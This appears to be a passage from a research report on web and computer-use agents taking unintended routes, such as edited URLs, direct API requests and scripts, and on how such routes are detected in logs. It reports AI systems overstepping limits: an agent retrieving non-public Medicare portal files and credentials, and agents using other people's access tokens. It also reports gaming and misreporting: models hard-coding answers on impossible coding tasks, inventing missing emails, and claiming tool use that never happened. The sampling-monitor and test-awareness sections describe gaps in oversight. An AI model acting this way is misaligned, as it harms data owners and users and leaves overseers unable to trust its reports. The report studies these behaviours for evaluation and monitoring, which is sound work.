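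Daniel Spitler found the web address while reading the iPad's operating-system code. The servers accepted only browsers that identified themselves as iPad browsers, so he changed his own browser's identification. He entered the number of a SIM card he had bought and saw his own email address. Then he changed one digit, and the server returned somebody else's. Spitler wrote a program to repeat this, Andrew Auernheimer helped him refine it, and between 5 and 8 June 2010 it collected 114,000 email addresses. Auernheimer gave the list to a journalist. AT&T fixed the flaw immediately after reporters contacted the company.

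Prosecutors charged Auernheimer with identity fraud and conspiracy to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The relevant part of the Act covers obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. The server's 114,000 replies show that the program obtained information, but they can't prove that it had permission. If a reply proved permission, nobody could commit this offence by getting a server to reply.

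A jury convicted Auernheimer, and the trial court sentenced him to 41 months in prison. In April 2014 the appeals court vacated the conviction because New Jersey, where prosecutors had charged him, was the wrong venue. Auernheimer was in Arkansas, Spitler was in California, and the servers were in Texas and Georgia. The Cyberlaw Clinic's *Third Circuit Vacates Andrew Auernheimer’s CFAA Conviction* (2014) gives the same ground, although the clinic had filed a brief on his behalf.

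The judges decided only the question of venue, so the ruling doesn't establish whether changing the digit was lawful. The law firm Seyfarth saw a hint in a footnote where, according to its *Third Circuit Signals Pro-Defendant Interpretation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2014), the court said the government hadn't proved unauthorised access under New Jersey's computer-crime law. The result didn't depend on that remark, so the remark offers limited guidance for later cases.

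An agent might change a digit in a URL, as Spitler did at first, to find out how the URL works. If a stranger's email address appears, the agent has learned that the server lacks an access check. Its user still has no reason to see other customers' details, so the agent should stop, avoid copying what it saw and tell the user what happened.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for a public statistic gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's later explanation. OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model on research questions, including one about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had trouble getting the figure and found a way into non-public parts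 of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

Published accounts describe the route in general terms. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an email that OpenAI sent on 10 September to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI wrote that the model had submitted commands through the public part of the site and that the server had run them without requiring a login. The email doesn't include the request itself. OpenAI also reported in the email that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, which conflicts with the company's statement later that month.

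According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had found a way around blocks that told it "no". Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, questions whether the agent needed to get around any blocks. He found an archived script from the portal that sent visitors to a guest endpoint that required no login. The files written to the server might have been chart images, which the portal had long created whenever someone requested a chart. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also doubted that the event was a hack in the normal sense.

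Martin's article appeared three days before OpenAI's fuller explanation. An open guest endpoint could explain how the agent got in without a password, but not why it ran commands and read source code. A visitor doesn't need to do either to get a table of medicine spending. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models accessed government websites in ways they were not authorised to.

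Permission was less clear on two other Australian sites. The public crime map in New South Wales gives visitors' browsers credentials for requesting data. When a model used the map's API, the server also returned configuration details and operational logs. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve aggregate survey statistics and configuration details from a health reporting system. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles initially said the activity on these sites appeared "entirely normal", but OpenAI later said it was unclear how much of the Victorian information should have been accessible, because that depends on the health agency's access policies. An agent can't infer those policies from a working key.

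### What the agent tells the user

When an agent accurately reports how it completed a task, the user can check whatever it skipped. If the shop's manager hadn't restricted how the agent could cancel the 40 orders, the message "40 orders cancelled" would give her no reason to look further. A better message would be, "I cancelled one order on the page and 39 by direct request, so I didn't see any warnings for those 39." She could then look through the orders and might find the one with the coffee machine before the customer complained.

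Telling the user about an indirect route afterwards doesn't bring back a shipped parcel or make a forbidden method acceptable. If an agent has only changed the sort order of a public list, it may not need to mention the change. Before it issues a refund or makes another hard-to-reverse change, it should describe the route to the user and wait for an answer.

The agent's account can also be wrong, as when it runs a script on a disabled button and reports that it has submitted a claim, so somebody may need to inspect the trajectory. OpenAI documented the Medicare incident almost two months after it happened, during a review of earlier runs. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, argued after the breach that companies should focus their evaluations on the pathways agents take rather than the outcomes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces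 PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*). Checking both makes more sense, because an evaluator needs the outcome to detect a false "Submitted" message.

### When nobody stated a restriction

People disagree most about tasks whose instructions don't mention the method. One view is that the task author is to blame if an agent breaks an unstated restriction. Most users want a result and would be annoyed to watch an agent click through ten pages for information it could have read on one. If an agent had to guess at hidden restrictions, it would either work slowly or keep asking questions. A test designer who wants the agent to click through the site can say so or remove the other actions. WebArena accepts any path to the right result by design.

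This view works badly when the task's author doesn't know the route exists. The manager who asks for 40 cancellations may never have heard of an endpoint, so we can't expect her to forbid using one. The view also doesn't account for people who had no part in writing the task. AT&T's customers didn't write Spitler's instructions, and a clearer research question wouldn't have given OpenAI's model any right to the Medicare server's internal files.

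The opposing view is that ordinary instructions carry unstated limits. Someone sent to buy a kettle knows not to take one from the shop's stockroom, even if the door is open and nobody told them not to. Similarly, asking an agent for a spending figure doesn't give it permission to run commands on the server that stores the figure. Users won't think to list most of the things they would object to, so an agent that follows only the written instructions will miss them.

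Under this view, it is hard to decide which limits an instruction implies. The address edit that ruins the design team's test is harmless for the shopper, even though the instruction, "find the cheapest kettle in stock", is the same for both. *OSWorld 2.0* treats the hotel booking as a safety failure, but some users would be grateful that the agent got past the pop-up. The view is also unfair to an agent that passes a vision test by reading an image description that the test's designer included in its observation.

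Test designers and software teams usually know that agents can edit URLs and run scripts, so it is reasonable to blame them for an incomplete brief. The design team could have prevented its useless result by writing, "Use only what a shopper can see and click." An ordinary user often can't write such an instruction, because she doesn't find out that the agent can send a direct request until it has sent one. The agent has this information beforehand, so it should tell her before sending a request that could harm her or someone else.

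## Tests that break the interface and watch what the agent does

The kettle shop's manager can tell an agent to use the orders page, not the API. But while the page works, it's hard for her to know whether the agent uses it because she asked or because it has had no reason to do anything else. Researchers can separate these explanations by breaking the page on purpose.

### A task with no permitted solution

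Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a test that breaks the interface. Anthropic's researchers started with tasks in graphical programs, each running in a container, an isolated environment with its own software and files. They edited the container so that the intended solution couldn't work. They also planted a workaround that the user would obviously not want the agent to use, such as a hidden API endpoint or credentials that would get it past a login page.

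The agent should tell the user about the problem and ask what to do. Unlike in most tests, a finished task counts against the agent here, because no permitted action could have produced it. For example, if the inbox contains no email from the supplier, an agent that forwards "the supplier's email" must have written it itself.

Anthropic measured how often a model took the planted opening. It also checked for "over-eagerness", its term for getting round the obstacle in some other way that the user likely didn't intend, without asking for approval. It then repeated the tasks with different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model), some of which explicitly encouraged over-eager behaviour while others discouraged it.

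### Invented emails and broken pages

Opus 4.6 took the planted openings slightly less often than Opus 4.5, but it was more over-eager than earlier models. Unlike them, it remained over-eager even when the system prompt discouraged this.

When a task involved forwarding an email that wasn't in the inbox, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote one with made-up details and sent it. In another task, it had to tag an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests) in a repository that didn't exist, so it created the repository and an issue to tag. When a website's controls were broken, it frequently ran JavaScript or called an accidentally exposed API, despite instructions to use only the GUI.

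| What the agent does | How Anthropic classes it | Does it bypass the visible controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a planted endpoint | Planted opening | Yes |
| Logs in with planted credentials | Planted opening | Not necessarily; it can type them into the login page |
| Writes the missing email and sends it | Over-eagerness | Not necessarily; the mail program's own buttons are enough |
| Creates the missing repository and issue | Over-eagerness | Not necessarily |
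| Runs a script or calls an exposed API when the page is broken | Over-eagerness | Yes |

The over-eagerness rate counts invented emails as well as scripts and API calls, so it doesn't measure how often a model bypasses the interface. A model that is over-eager in 24 of 100 runs might have invented an email in 20 and run a script in four, or the reverse. Anthropic describes the scripts and API calls as frequent but gives no separate figure for them.

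They are still strong evidence that an agent may disregard a written limit on its method, because the instructions explicitly allowed only the GUI. The evidence is slightly weaker because Anthropic saw each of these behaviours under at least one system prompt but doesn't specify which. If the GUI-only instruction came with a prompt that encouraged workarounds, the model had conflicting orders, and breaking one of them is less serious than breaking a single clear order.

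Opus 4.6 used fewer planted openings than its predecessor but found more workarounds of its own, possibly because using stolen credentials resembles the cheating that developers train models to avoid, while creating a missing repository can look like ordinary helpfulness. Anthropic's coding tests show a similar split. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 never cheated on problems from Anthropic's training distribution that earlier models had cheated on. On coding problems that Anthropic had deliberately made impossible, Opus 4.5 cheated 55% of the time and Opus 4.6 cheated 50% of the time. Avoiding familiar cheats is therefore poor evidence of how a model will behave when it gets stuck.

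### Prompting as a remedy

Later in February, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a generally less capable model than Opus 4.6, reported results from the same GUI test. By default, Sonnet 4.6 was even more over-eager than Opus 4.6, and it used the same kinds of workarounds, such as inventing an email. A system prompt that discouraged over-eager actions easily reduced these workarounds, which hadn't worked for Opus 4.6.

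Opus 4.6 was the more restrained model by default rate, but Sonnet 4.6 might have been a better choice for a developer who planned to write a careful system prompt. The default rate measures how often a model uses workarounds when nobody has mentioned them, and the rate under a discouraging prompt measures how far it follows an instruction to avoid them.

Anthropic published exact figures for the impossible coding problems, so the effect of an instruction is easier to see in that test. Models usually cheat on these problems by hard-coding, which means writing the answers the automatic checks expect into the program instead of solving the problem. The instruction prohibited hard-coding and asked the model to report any unreasonable or infeasible task.

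| Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% | 33 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% | 27 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% | 20 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 28% | 12 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 23% | 7 points |

The instruction reduced cheating in all five models, but each still cheated at least a fifth of the time. Opus 4.6 also responded to it much more than Sonnet 4.6 did, the reverse of the GUI result. So developers need to test such an instruction with the model and kind of task it is for, because a model that follows one while writing code may not follow one while operating a website.

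The coding instruction had the advantage of naming the cheat. That is harder in a graphical program, where an agent can get around an obstacle in many ways. "Use only the GUI" rules out the script, but the agent can still type the invented email and send it with the mail program's own buttons. Adding "Don't make up missing items" would rule out the email too, but on its own that instruction would still allow the script.

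A broader instruction can cover both. For a separate set of coding tasks, Anthropic used a prompt that told the model to stop and ask if anything seemed wrong, and to report failures honestly instead of working around them. With this prompt, its model Claude Mythos Preview almost always avoided irreversible operations. Anthropic's descriptions of the GUI test omit the prompts' wording, so other developers can't copy the ones that worked. A broad instruction also has a drawback, because an agent that follows it strictly will interrupt the user over a page that would have loaded on the second attempt.

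A model may also interpret a rule in a way that lets it continue. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a case from internal use in which the model considered a rule against fetching web pages by command, reasoned that the rule didn't apply, and broke it.

Prompting is therefore a reasonable way to make workarounds rarer, but it can't prevent all of them. If an action would do serious harm, the developer should remove the agent's ability to take it. Withholding the script tool makes scripts harder to run, though a full desktop may still offer other ways to run them. It doesn't stop the agent from inventing emails. The application could show the user each message and wait for her approval, which would catch an invented email if she notices that she never received the original.

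### Later models and a changed test

Anthropic used an updated version of the GUI test for Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it released only to a limited group. It doesn't explain what it changed, but its description of the new version no longer mentions planted openings. In this version, Mythos Preview was less over-eager by default than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it responded more to prompts. It still used similar workarounds. For example, it sometimes created an issue when it was asked to tag one that didn't exist.

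Anthropic published the rates in a chart but not in the text. In an unofficial online summary, the page *Claude Opus 4.6* lists rates under a neutral prompt of 24% for Opus 4.6 and 13.3% for Mythos Preview. Another page, *Section 4a*, lists rates under the discouraging prompt of 31.6% for Opus 4.6, 20.6% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's text supports the conclusion that Mythos Preview did best, but the exact numbers are someone else's reading of the chart.

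If the summary is right, Opus 4.6 became more over-eager when the prompt told it not to be, rising from 24% to 31.6%. The summary may have misread a bar, or the increase may be chance. With *n* independent runs under each prompt and rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the difference stands out from chance at the usual 95% level when *n* is at least about

1.96² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

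For 24% and 31.6%, this gives about 265 runs under each prompt. The larger gap between 24% and 13.3% needs about 100 runs per model. Anthropic's description of the test doesn't give the number of runs, so the apparent increase is weak evidence that the prompt backfired. The increase is consistent with Anthropic's earlier finding that discouraging Opus 4.6 didn't solve the problem.

The impossible coding problems are another reason to be careful when comparing figures from different cards. In February, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 cheated on 23% of them when told not to. The unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card gives 37.5% for the same model with a similar instruction. Either Anthropic changed something about the test or the summary is wrong. In both the coding and GUI tests, the safest comparisons are between models in the same chart.

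Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, reports a lower rate than for any earlier Claude model under every system prompt Anthropic tried. Prompts that discouraged over-eagerness reduced the rate further. Anthropic now says it introduced the GUI test with Mythos Preview, not with Opus 4.6. This suggests that it was still using the updated version and that the February results don't belong to the same series.

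Anthropic also tested Opus 5, released in July, in a broader automated behavioural audit, where one model puts another through simulated scenarios and a judge model scores the result. Anthropic found significantly less reckless behaviour than in earlier models, but Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Claude Mythos 5. A model can therefore become less reckless without getting better at following a rule such as "use only the GUI". The audit covers many other situations, so its result can't be used as an over-eagerness rate.

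Anthropic designed these tests and ran them on its own models. It had a commercial interest in good results, although it published the poor results for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An outside group would need the edited containers, the prompts and the grading rules to repeat the GUI test exactly.

A newer model may also behave better because it recognises the test. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 easily told fully simulated sessions from real ones when asked to judge their realism, but found this harder when sessions used real coding tools in an isolated environment. The GUI test also runs real software, which may make it harder to recognise as a test, but an email that doesn't exist could still reveal it. Opus 4.8's behaviour changed only modestly when Anthropic suppressed its internal signs of test awareness. Those experiments didn't use the GUI test, so they offer only indirect reassurance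 about its results.

### Impossible tasks and ordinary faults

An over-eagerness rate applies only to tasks that the agent can't complete as asked. Suppose a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks a month and 1% of them are impossible. At a rate of 24%, the agent would improvise on 24 of the 100 impossible tasks, or 0.24% of the total. At 13.3%, it would improvise on about 13. If a software update broke a page the agent used for half its work, the number of improvised tasks could rise sharply even though the model hadn't changed.

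Most faults on real websites also leave the agent more permitted options than those in Anthropic's test. A page may load a minute later, a button may work in another browser, or the user may be happy for the agent to use the API if it asks first. The agent then has to choose between waiting, trying another permitted route and asking the user. A test with no permitted solution can't measure how well the agent makes that choice.

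The deliberate booking errors in REAL more closely resemble these ordinary faults. The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* were meant to be possible, so comparing its bypass rate with Anthropic's figures can't show how much more often agents bypass a page when it breaks.

Researchers could run the same task with a working page and with a broken one, each with and without an instruction to use only the GUI, and record every script and direct request. If an agent bypassed the working page in 10 of 100 runs and the broken page in 40 of 100, the fault would account for 30 of the 40 bypasses. If the GUI-only instruction reduced the 40 to 5, a developer would know how much it helps when the page fails. The researchers would have to count invented emails and other fabrications separately, since an agent can produce those without leaving the intended interface.

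## How unintended routes are found in records of agent runs

Workarounds were easy to recognise in Anthropic's GUI test because the researchers had broken the page themselves and knew that no permitted action could finish the task. Ordinary runs have no planted obstacle, and most unusual steps in them are harmless, so an analyst has to pick out the few that matter from the records of what the agent did.

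### A short log

Suppose the kettle shop's manager tells an agent, "Give the customer on order 61040 a £5 credit for her late parcel. Use the form on the order page." The agent can click, type, go to addresses and run scripts. It replies, "I've added the £5 credit." The analyst starts by collecting the agent's actions and the network trace, and putting them in order of time:

| Time | Agent's action | Browser's request |
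|---|---|---|
| 10:00:02 | Goes to `/admin/orders?search=61040` | GET `/admin/orders?search=61040` |
| 10:00:09 | Clicks "Order 61040" | GET `/admin/orders/61040` |
| 10:00:17 | Clicks "Add credit", which opens a form | None |
| 10:00:25 | Types "5" and clicks "Save" | None |
| 10:00:30 | None | GET `/api/notifications` |
| 10:00:41 | Runs a script | POST `/api/credits` with `order=61040&amount=5` |
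| 10:00:48 | Reloads the page | GET `/admin/orders/61040` |

Next, the analyst flags every step that might be an unintended route. Four useful signs are an address that no earlier page linked to, a request without a matching click, a script call, and a change to the site's data without a submitted form. Three rows here show these signs. The agent wrote the search address itself, the request for notifications had no matching action, and a script sent the POST that changed the shop's records.

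The analyst then reads what happened around each flagged step. The search address is the one the page's search box produces. The page sends the notification request automatically every 30 seconds. But the screenshot from before the script ran shows a red message under the form, "Choose a reason". The page had not saved the credit because it had no reason, and the agent used the script to send it without one.

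Finally, the analyst compares the flagged steps with the task's terms. The manager restricted only how the agent adds the credit, so using the search address was allowed. Running the script broke her instruction, and the agent's reply didn't mention it. If she had asked only for the credit, running the script wouldn't have broken an instruction, but the record would still lack a reason that the accounts department may need. The analyst therefore needs the log and the exact wording of the task and any standing instructions.

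It also helps to record the requests each button normally sends by having a person use it once. The analyst can then compare the agent's requests with that list instead of guessing which ones belong to a click.

### What each record leaves out

With screenshots alone, the analyst would have seen a form with an error message, then an order page with a £5 credit. The agent would have appeared to correct the form, because screenshots don't show the request that added the credit.

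When an agent runs a script, the action log has an entry for it, but some logs record only that a script ran. Even the full code may not show what was sent. If the code is `saveCredit(5)`, it calls a function in the page's own scripts, and the analyst has to read that function to find out.

The network trace shows the POST, but it can't show an agent reading answers in source code the browser has already downloaded, or changing a value in localStorage. A browser trace also omits requests the agent sends from a separate shell. A click and a script that triggers the same button can leave identical traces, as in the kettle example in the first section.

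Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, which may explain why they chose a route. But a model can exploit a loophole without mentioning it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) presents TRACE, a method that detects such cases by measuring how much reasoning the model needs, on the assumption that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the problem. TRACE worked on maths and coding tasks with loopholes either in the prompt or in the model that scored the answers. Grouping runs by their TRACE scores also helped uncover previously unknown loopholes.

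Low effort is a weaker sign for web agents, because a legitimate route can save effort too. An agent that changes `sort=` in a URL needs less reasoning than one that works through three menus, and the user may not mind.

The evidence an analyst needs may not exist if nobody recorded it during the run. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of automated methods, lists among the field's open problems whether there is enough evidence and whether the conclusions researchers draw from logs are valid.

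### How WebArena Verified uses network traces

*WebArena Verified*, the audited version of WebArena, scores runs using network traces from HAR files, a standard format in which a browser saves its requests and the server's responses. In one example from ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, the scoring program looks for a request to a shop's `/reports/sales` page with the query parameters `from=02/01/2023` and `to=02/28/2023`. An agent passes whether it fills in the two date fields or types the full URL.

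Task authors can adjust how strict the check is. According to ServiceNow's reference page *NetworkEventEvaluator*, they can require an exact address, only its beginning, or a match to a text pattern, and they can list parameters to ignore. By default, the program checks only the most recent matching request, so it may miss an earlier attempt that went wrong.

One optional setting can reveal an edited address by checking the "referer" header (misspelled in the standard). When a user follows a link, the browser normally sends the previous page's address in this header. In ServiceNow's example, a visit to `/checkout` counts only if the referer is `/cart`. An agent that types the checkout address normally sends no referer and fails. But a script that opens the checkout from the cart page would normally send the right referer, and a shell command can include any referer.

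The network check often doesn't apply to tasks that only involve finding information, which ServiceNow notes may not need one. The demonstration task in *WebArena Verified* is to find the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. Without a network check, agents get the same score on a task like this whether they open a report, call an API or read data hidden in the page.

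So the test mainly uses traces to decide whether an agent did the task, and shows the agent's route only when the task's author required a particular one. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* gave each agent credit for passing any check suited to how that agent worked. This is fair to agents that call APIs, but the score then shows little about which route an agent took.

The stored traces could still help researchers study unintended routes. Researchers can rescore an old run without restarting the websites, so they could apply a new rule, such as counting every POST request that wasn't caused by a click. They would also need the action logs. Anthropic ran Sonnet 4.6 on the test five times with the official prompts and scoring program, and it beat Opus 4.6 on the full set. The published results are success rates, so they don't show which routes either model used.

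### Reviews of many runs

Researchers often have a language model read agent logs first, because people can't read thousands of them closely. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 21,730 runs on nine tests of agents. The researchers used Docent to search 1,634 of these runs, which came from AssistantBench, a test of web research, and from two tests of scientific computing. Docent uses a language model to find behaviour in transcripts that fits a written description.

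The descriptions covered six areas, including shortcuts, failed tool calls and violations of instructions about how to do the task. In eight cases, agents found AssistantBench's reference answers online, either in a copy of the dataset or in a research paper. Some agents also scored better by guessing from common patterns than by doing the required search. Through the analysis, the researchers also discovered that the instructions for one ready-made customer-service agent in their own set-up contained examples from the test it was taking, and they had to discard its completed runs.

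The main results include no separate figure for site-mechanics routes. A direct request to a hidden endpoint, for example, could have been counted as a shortcut or as a broken instruction. The log analysis also left out Online-Mind2Web, the test in the study where agents most often have to use filters on live sites. The researchers read a sample of the runs Docent had flagged, so they could estimate how often its flags were right, but not how many shortcuts it missed, because those are in the runs it didn't flag.

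*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines 2,518 long runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Among the computer-use runs that completed their task, 23% still contained an identifiable first mistake. In a separate safety audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 65 unsafe actions. The agents generally hadn't needed to take these actions and didn't acknowledge them. A search for suspicious text patterns would have missed 77% of them, and 54% had been marked correct in the study's step-by-step labels.

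The four signs in the kettle shop example work much like such a search, so an analyst who relies only on them could miss most of what matters. The comparison is loose, though, because an unsafe action may use only visible buttons, and the total number of unsafe actions depended on which model was the judge.

Researchers can also test automatic judges by comparing them with people. For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts labelled more than 1,300 web-agent runs for success, side effects and needless repetition, and the researchers compared 12 language-model judges with the experts. They found that judges could agree more closely with the experts when given a simpler representation of the run, and that the rule-based checks used in many tests reject many runs that experts consider valid.

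Neither finding applies directly to unintended routes, because none of the three labels records which route the agent took. An expert could give the same labels to an agent that ticked a filter and one that edited the web address. A simplified record may contain enough to judge success but omit the request that would reveal a workaround. A rule can also reject a good run, so a failed check isn't evidence that the agent did something improper.

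In *WebDS*, Hsu, Yam and colleagues (2026) name "shortcut-taking" as one of the main new failures of web agents, which sounds related to this report's subject. Their test has 870 tasks that combine browsing with data analysis. They examined 764 failed runs by hand and put 97 (12.6%) under "effort allocation", the category that includes shortcuts. In one run, an agent couldn't get the number of an artist's releases from the music database MusicBrainz, so it gave an incorrect total from Wikipedia.

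The agent in that run used a less reliable source, but it found the source by an ordinary search. None of the failure categories or examples involves an edited address, a direct request or a script in the page. Hsu and colleagues also let researchers give agents any tools they like, including Python and a command line, and don't restrict how an agent explores a site, so a direct request wouldn't break the test's rules. They analysed only failures, so the 764 runs don't include any shortcut that led to the right answer.

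### Anthropic's internal monitoring and training review

Anthropic has searched larger collections of records, mostly from software work. While its staff tried early versions of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a monitor based on Opus 4.5 checked about 10% of the agent's actions. Sonnet 4.5 then helped analyse the flagged actions. The monitor found occasional incidents like those staff had reported, such as aggressive attempts to get login tokens.

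Two of the staff reports describe something close to a site-mechanics route. In one, the agent had to propose a code change on GitHub but wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it found an access token on an internal system and used it, although it knew the token belonged to someone else. In the other, the agent needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a token for the chat service Slack on the computer and used a command-line program to question a chatbot in a public channel, from the user's account.

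Anthropic monitored Sonnet 4.6 in the same way. When a user asked the model to fetch Slack messages, it searched the computer's files for a token and for a key to decrypt cookies. Anthropic considered the worst examples less concerning than those from Opus 4.6, but noted that staff had used Sonnet 4.6 less.

A 10% sample of actions can easily miss an incident. If each action is sampled independently, an incident with only one revealing action has a 10% chance of being caught, and an incident with five has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵). Anthropic doesn't say how many incidents the monitor found, so its account shows that such behaviour occurs but not how often.

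Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts sampled from much of Opus 4.6's training. Sonnet 4.5 summarised them, then rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. The most common problems included misrepresenting tool results and over-eagerness. The reviewers also saw Opus 4.6 claim to have used tools that had failed or that it had never called. Summaries make this many transcripts manageable, but they may leave out a single direct request in a long run. Anthropic published no counts from this review either.

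The choice of sample can reverse a result. Anthropic used conversations from its website and app to compare how often Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 misrepresented how much of a task they had done. In conversations that users had rated or automatic filters had flagged, Opus 4.6 did this more often than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 did it less often when Anthropic took conversations in which two older models had misbehaved and had both Opus models answer in their place. These were mostly chats, not runs by web agents, but a study of unintended routes could have the same problem if it looked only at runs that users had complained about.

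### Detectors that miss cases

A first search for unintended solutions can miss some of them. In March 2026, an improved detector found more in Anthropic's runs of its own models on BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The original detector had missed three in the single-agent runs of Opus 4.6 and nine in those of Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic marked them as wrong, which lowered Opus 4.6's score by 0.24 percentage points and Sonnet 4.6's by 0.71.

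In a multi-agent setup, the improved detector flagged 11 solutions for each model. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those questions, Opus 4.6 still got 8 of its 11 right, and Sonnet 4.6 got 5. An agent that takes a shortcut may therefore be able to do the task without it, but an analyst can't tell whether it can from the first run alone.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) directly tests detectors of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task. Its dataset, TRACE, is unrelated to the method of the same name that measures reasoning effort. A coding agent generated the dataset's 517 software-engineering runs, and people verified them. The runs cover 54 kinds of reward hacking. In the contrastive version of the test, the detector compares runs with one another instead of judging each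 one alone.

Wang and colleagues, who built BenchJack, say this work found detection far from reliable even with such comparisons. That is a reason to be cautious about every count that relied on a language model to do the searching. But the result doesn't measure how well a detector would find an edited address, because the dataset contains no web tasks and its runs are synthetic.

Wang and colleagues cite a study by Stein and colleagues that found failures often become detectable only in a collection of runs. The city quiz with answers in its script shows how this can happen. Suppose a researcher knows from a separate test that an agent recognises six of the ten cities. If it guesses the other four, it has a 1 in 256 chance of a perfect score. One perfect run could be luck, but 20 would be strong evidence that the agent was getting the answers some other way, even if every record showed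 only ordinary clicks.

### Estimating how common these routes are

None of these studies separately measures how often agents use site-mechanics routes in ordinary runs. The closest figures are from *OSWorld 2.0*, for unusually long tasks, and from WebFovea, for an early version of a single agent.

To estimate how often runs ordinarily use an unintended route, a researcher would have to allow for the detector's mistakes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs, or 5%, use one. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of those runs, and a specificity of 95%, so it does not flag 95% of the others.

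| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used an unintended route | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Didn't use one | About 48 | About 902 | 950 |

The detector classifies nearly 95% of the runs correctly, but more than half of its flags are false alarms. If only 1% of runs used an unintended route, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every 9 correct flags, so fewer than one flag in six would be correct.

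Reporting the share of flagged runs as the rate would also give 9.25% instead of 5%. A researcher who knows the detector's sensitivity and specificity can correct for this:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, the formula gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85, or 5%. But the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity is really 93% but the researcher assumes 95%, the detector flags about 11% of the runs and the formula gives 7.2% instead of 5%.

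To measure these two properties, people have to read some of the runs. Reading all 93 flagged runs would separate the 45 real cases from the false alarms. The five missed cases are harder to find among the 907 or so unflagged runs. A researcher who reads 100 of those at random has about a 56% chance of seeing none of the five, and might conclude that the detector catches everything. A check that takes less reading is to add runs in which researchers deliberately had an agent edit an address or send a direct request, and count how many the detector flags. But these planted runs may be easier to spot than those an agent produces by itself, so the check can overstate how many real cases the detector catches.
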